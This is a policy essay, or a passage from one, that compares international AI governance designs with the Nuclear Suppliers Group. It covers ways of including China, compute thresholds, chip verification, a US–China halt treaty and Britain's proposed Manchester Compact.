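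So far American companies have moved away from giving Chinese investors a stake. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reported in June 2026 that some American AI companies were excluding Chinese investors as they went public. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that in November Anthropic kept institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong out of its share offering, and that several banks refused their orders, citing American rules on defence exports.

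Investors wanted about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, so it did not need Chinese money. The exclusion of Chinese investors applied to the offering, and some may still be able to buy shares on the market or own them through funds. But Bostrom's plan depends on persuading a rival that it is welcome, and China would be hard to persuade now.

### What would make an offer worth accepting

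| What China would get | MacAskill's plan, as a later member | MacAskill's plan, in good standing | MAGIC | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A place below the founders | Recognition that it follows the rules | Possibly joint leadership | The standing of a large investor |
| Voice | Some when founders disagree, or none | Almost none | Undecided | Depends on the class of shares |
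| Access | Profits, chips and use of models | A small profit share, use of some models, and trade | Scientific results and later economic gains | Dividends, and products the host allows it to buy |
| Protection against later exclusion | Four founders can prevent it | Depends on how members put the question | A promise of inclusion | Property law and perhaps a shared shutdown system |

MAGIC offers China the most if China can negotiate as a founder, but it requires the greatest trust between the two powers. Good standing is easier to arrange because the members give up little, but for the same reason it may not offer China enough. Open global investment would not require China to stop its own projects, so China could accept it and still race as hard as before.

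Protection against later exclusion may be the easiest part of MacAskill's plan to improve. Under the draft, the founders can amend the treaty without the consent of later members, so they could reduce China's equity or end its right to buy chips after China had closed its own programme. The founders could promise not to remove these benefits without China's consent and still decide how to build and release models. A place in a shutdown system like Bostrom's would give China some means of enforcing that promise, though only if other countries acted with it.

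The founders would want an exception in case China broke its own promises, for example by training a forbidden model in secret. But if they alone decided whether it had done so, the protection would be worth little. Both sides would need a method of checking that neither controlled.

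## Designs that put mutual restraint beside the project or in its place

Every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follows the same export guidelines, including the countries that wrote them. Most plans for a joint AGI project would instead have outsiders stop their most advanced training runs while the project continued its own. Other designs would limit the leading countries too, and some would include China among the governments that set the limits.

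China would benefit from American restraint even if nobody shared a model with it. But the United States would have to slow its AI development while it is ahead, and Britain's plan for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027 does not include such a slowdown.

### An inspection agency and an agreement on chips

Belfield proposes other institutions alongside the allied partnership. Each government would first require its companies to give notice of their largest training runs, guard against theft, report on their data centres and share safety tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then align these national rules, check that countries applied them, and help spread the benefits of AI. The agency would start with shared tests of new AI models and send inspectors into data centres only much later. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its own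 model for inspections.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply with the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not easily stockpile them and then leave.

To detect smuggling, a registry would record each transfer of these chips, and auditors would check a random sample. The chips could also help prove their location. An inspector would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would put the chip within 150 kilometres of the inspector.

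Unlike current export controls, this offers China a way to regain access to chips by accepting verification. The supplier regimes never promised their members access to anything. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fears of espionage. China would then face inspections under rules written by other countries, and those countries would decide whether it complied.

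China accepted something similar when it based its 1997 nuclear export rules on the NSG's list, years before it had a say in that list. But those rules covered China's exports, whereas the agency's inspectors would examine China's own most advanced AI work. Belfield acknowledges that critics might object to the chip agreement as they object to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous capability.

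Belfield would also let outsiders check on the allied project. It could become the main site for arms-control-style monitoring, perhaps with inspections. Cryptographic methods could confirm how the project used its chips without revealing the work itself. The international agency could also oversee the companies that received copies of the project's models.

This might reassure China that the project was following its own safety rules, but it would not limit how powerful the project became. American and Russian inspectors under the 1991 START treaty could compare what they found with agreed ceilings on warheads and missiles. Belfield proposes no such ceiling for the allied project, so China might learn that a huge training run was about to begin and have no right to object.

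### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, possibly for decades. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which doubted that threats of sabotage could keep a stable peace.

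The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban would affect work that both countries already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

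Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a country that wanted to cheat quickly would need a much larger secret cluster, or many small ones working together.

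Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they propose that governments interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

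The United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council, which would set policy. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical staff. Before a monitored training run could start, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve it in writing. Each country would keep using its own satellites and intelligence agencies to look for cheating. China would gain recognition as an equal of the United States and have one of two votes, compared with one of 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

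Taiwan is a complication because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

Under the draft, the United States would lose its lead, and both countries would forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries that no one else joined would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose denying AI chips to countries that stay out, and using sanctions or stronger measures against any that try to build superintelligence.

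### A treaty that lets development continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic, conditional treaty. Companies could keep building larger models, but national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would examine any model above a computing threshold at intervals during its development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause the work.

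The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. In the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, it ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

Scholefield and colleagues say their conditional treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. They also reject an exemption for an international laboratory, so an allied AGI consortium would have to pause a model that failed the treaty's tests, just as a Chinese company would. The Multinational AGI Consortium, by contrast, would let one central facility do what its members had banned everywhere else.

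The difficulty is deciding who gives the tests. Institutes may be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if its developer is in their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. American and Chinese officials would judge their own country's models, and each side could suspect the other of leniency. An international body could inspect data centres, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest, but counting chips would not show whether a safety test had been conducted honestly.

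The tests are also immature. A model that passes may still be dangerous in ways nobody thought to test, so an order to pause would often depend on judgment. Governments would probably disagree most when the model was valuable.

### Limits on AI that does AI research

MacAskill would restrict much less. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues that governments should limit AI that poses major risks, permit generally beneficial AI, such as cancer screening, and encourage AI that helps address those risks, such as forecasting. The most important limit would be on AI that can do AI research, because it could speed up its own development.

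*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that abilities useful for weapons or cyberattacks could improve too quickly for governments to notice and respond, and that a stolen model might keep improving itself.

Under narrow limits, each country would give up far less than under a general halt. Companies could still sell most of their products, and China could use AI in its factories and hospitals. MacAskill thinks narrow limits could therefore win support from industry and reduce the incentive to race, but he is uncertain whether they are technically feasible.

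One reason for doubt is that the skills an AI system needs for ordinary programming are also useful for AI research. A ban on those skills would remove much of what companies sell. Governments might instead ban certain uses, but then they would have to know how each company used its models internally.

There is some common ground to build on. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes how rules in several countries have converged on testing for a few grave dangers before release and on reporting serious incidents. But these countries have not necessarily agreed to stop when a model fails the tests.

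Forethought has also published an idea for starting such negotiations. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties, so China could help write the rules. But a month is very little time, given that the United States and China spent most of a decade negotiating over missile exports alone.

### How the designs compare with the NSG

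| | What members forgo | Who writes the rules | What access follows | Who can block entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Some nuclear sales | All members, by consensus | None by right | Any member |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Training runs that break safety rules, and chip sales to countries that do not comply | Probably the United States and its allies | Advanced chips | The countries that control the chip supply |
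| US–China draft | Large training runs and some AI research | The United States and China | Chips for permitted uses | Either power can keep others off the council |
| Conditional treaty | Models that testers find too dangerous | Treaty members, with safety institutes setting thresholds | Possibly trade and shared benefits | Undecided, but it needs both powers |
| Narrow limits | AI that automates AI research, and other grave dangers | Undecided | Continued use of most AI | Undecided |

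The US–China draft comes closest to the NSG in giving members a say, while Belfield's plan is clearest about access. Of the three, only the NSG mainly restricts sales. When a country refuses to train a model, it gives up a capability it wanted for itself rather than an export order.

Like other restraint regimes, a limit on training also has the weakness of benefiting outsiders. If the allies alone stopped at 10^24 operations, China could catch up without giving anything up and would have little reason to join. The US–China draft deals with this by requiring both powers to take part from the start. A halt that ended as soon as one power broke it would also discourage cheating, for the same reason that the three-supplier club held together when any departure would dissolve it.

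### Working through an offer to China

An allied consortium could offer China a bargain assembled from these designs. Both sides would stop training above a size they set together, and each would send inspectors to the other's data centres. As long as China complied, it could buy advanced chips in ten equal instalments for use in declared facilities. The four conditions for entry to the consortium would also apply to this bargain.

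China would first have to want the bargain. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that senior Chinese officials, including Premier Li Qiang, had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI. An equal ceiling on training would also suit China, which has fewer chips, and would let it keep its own models and engineers. In return, it would have to admit American inspectors and give up its chance of taking the lead. The bargain seems more attractive to China than depending on a cluster in the United States, though its leaders might disagree.

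The members would also have to agree, which looks like the hardest condition to meet. In the three-supplier example, worries about relative gains did not prevent a bargain over restraint, but the existing members did not have to restrain themselves any further when the newcomer joined. In this case they would have to stop as well, and the side that was ahead would give up more under an equal ceiling. Washington would have to fear an accident, or a Chinese attack on the project, more than it valued its lead. Selling chips to China would make agreement even harder, since China could use them to run existing models for its armed forces.

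Without an agreement, China can keep building models that are a few months behind, partly on chips it has smuggled or rented abroad. The members could make this less attractive by cutting off its access to those chips. They could also make clear that they would not stop unless China did, because if they paused anyway, China would benefit from their restraint without having to stop.

The last condition is that China can rely on the offer. In the invented figures used earlier for a promise to share AGI later, China values its own programme at 80 and the bargain at 100. If it had to stop its programme first and was rewarded only at the end, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure that the members were honest.

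Making the exchange in stages lowers that figure considerably. If the members cheated at the first stage, China would lose a tenth of its programme's value, or 8, and could resume the rest, worth 72. If q is the probability that the members are honest, the offer is worth 100q + 72(1 − q) to China, which exceeds 80 once q is above about 29 percent. A later breach would hurt China less, because it would already have received some chips and some American restraint.

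This assumes that China could restart at full strength. If the first interruption halved the value of what remained, from 72 to 36, China would need to be about 69 percent sure. It would therefore want to keep its engineers and data centres ready, but the readier it was, the faster it could break the agreement, which would worry the members. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk by letting existing chips survive.

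### Giving up a lead

A country that joined the NSG lost some orders, mostly from a handful of customers, whereas under a general halt the United States would give up a military and commercial lead in what many of its officials regard as a decisive technology. Scher and colleagues respond that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be unacceptable. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts the estimate, but Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

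Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, which shows that leading powers can agree to reduce what they already have. But the treaty also let Britain and the United States keep larger battle fleets than Japan, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI treaty could likewise set a lower limit for China, which would make it easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing.

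The conditional treaty would require the leader to give up the least, since American companies could stay ahead as long as their models passed. For the same reason, it would offer China less American restraint.

### Checking software

Anyone can copy a trained model onto ordinary storage, so a model is much easier to hide than a reactor. Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor the training run, which needs an enormous data centre and specialised chips. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Roughly one in 400,000 chips is relevant.

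Those companies are all in the United States and allied countries, so they could track their own sales but not the smaller number of AI chips that China makes for itself. To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police use power records, customs data and surprise inspections.

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. The most feasible methods can help find a data centre but reveal little about what its chips are doing.

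It is hard to choose a limit that is both easy to verify and acceptable to states. A ceiling on all large training runs would require them to give up a lot, but a violation would leave physical evidence because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. A ban on AI that does AI research would require them to give up less, but a violation might look like any other programming.

### A rival with a veto

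When the NSG considered China's application, members of Congress worried that a country able to block decisions might hinder the group's work. The same worry applies to a council on which China has one of two votes.

Under the draft treaty, the existing limits stay in force if the two powers cannot agree, so neither China nor the United States could use its veto to escape them. But the limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved, and either country could block that. The head of the technical staff could tighten them alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Inspectors from either country could also refuse to approve the other's monitored training runs, so a dispute over trade or Taiwan might delay ordinary commercial work.

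Excluding China would avoid these delays but leave China free to ignore the limits. A fixed list of reasons for refusing a training run, with a neutral panel to hear appeals, might do more to prevent obstruction.

Many other governments might object to a council of two that decided what everyone else could build, much as China once objected to suppliers' cartels. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that takes the case for restraint seriously, warns that many international versions of restraint tend to concentrate power, and such a council would be a clear example.

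### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British government hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the announcement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

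The compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

None of this is yet a bargain like the ones above. The announcement names no training run or capability that a country must give up, and it offers no chips in return for compliance. It also does not mention China. As a G20 member, China would have a place in the negotiations without applying for one, but the rules it helped write would require little of either power.

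Britain offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. This work resembles the first steps toward Belfield's agency. The institute's independent checks could also become the tests in the conditional treaty if governments added a duty to pause any model that failed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, so Britain may start the talks without a domestic law to offer as a model.

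Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain also needs the United States and China to take part. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global AI rules, so Britain will probably find it easier to get both countries to sign an agreement on incident reporting than one that limits what they build.
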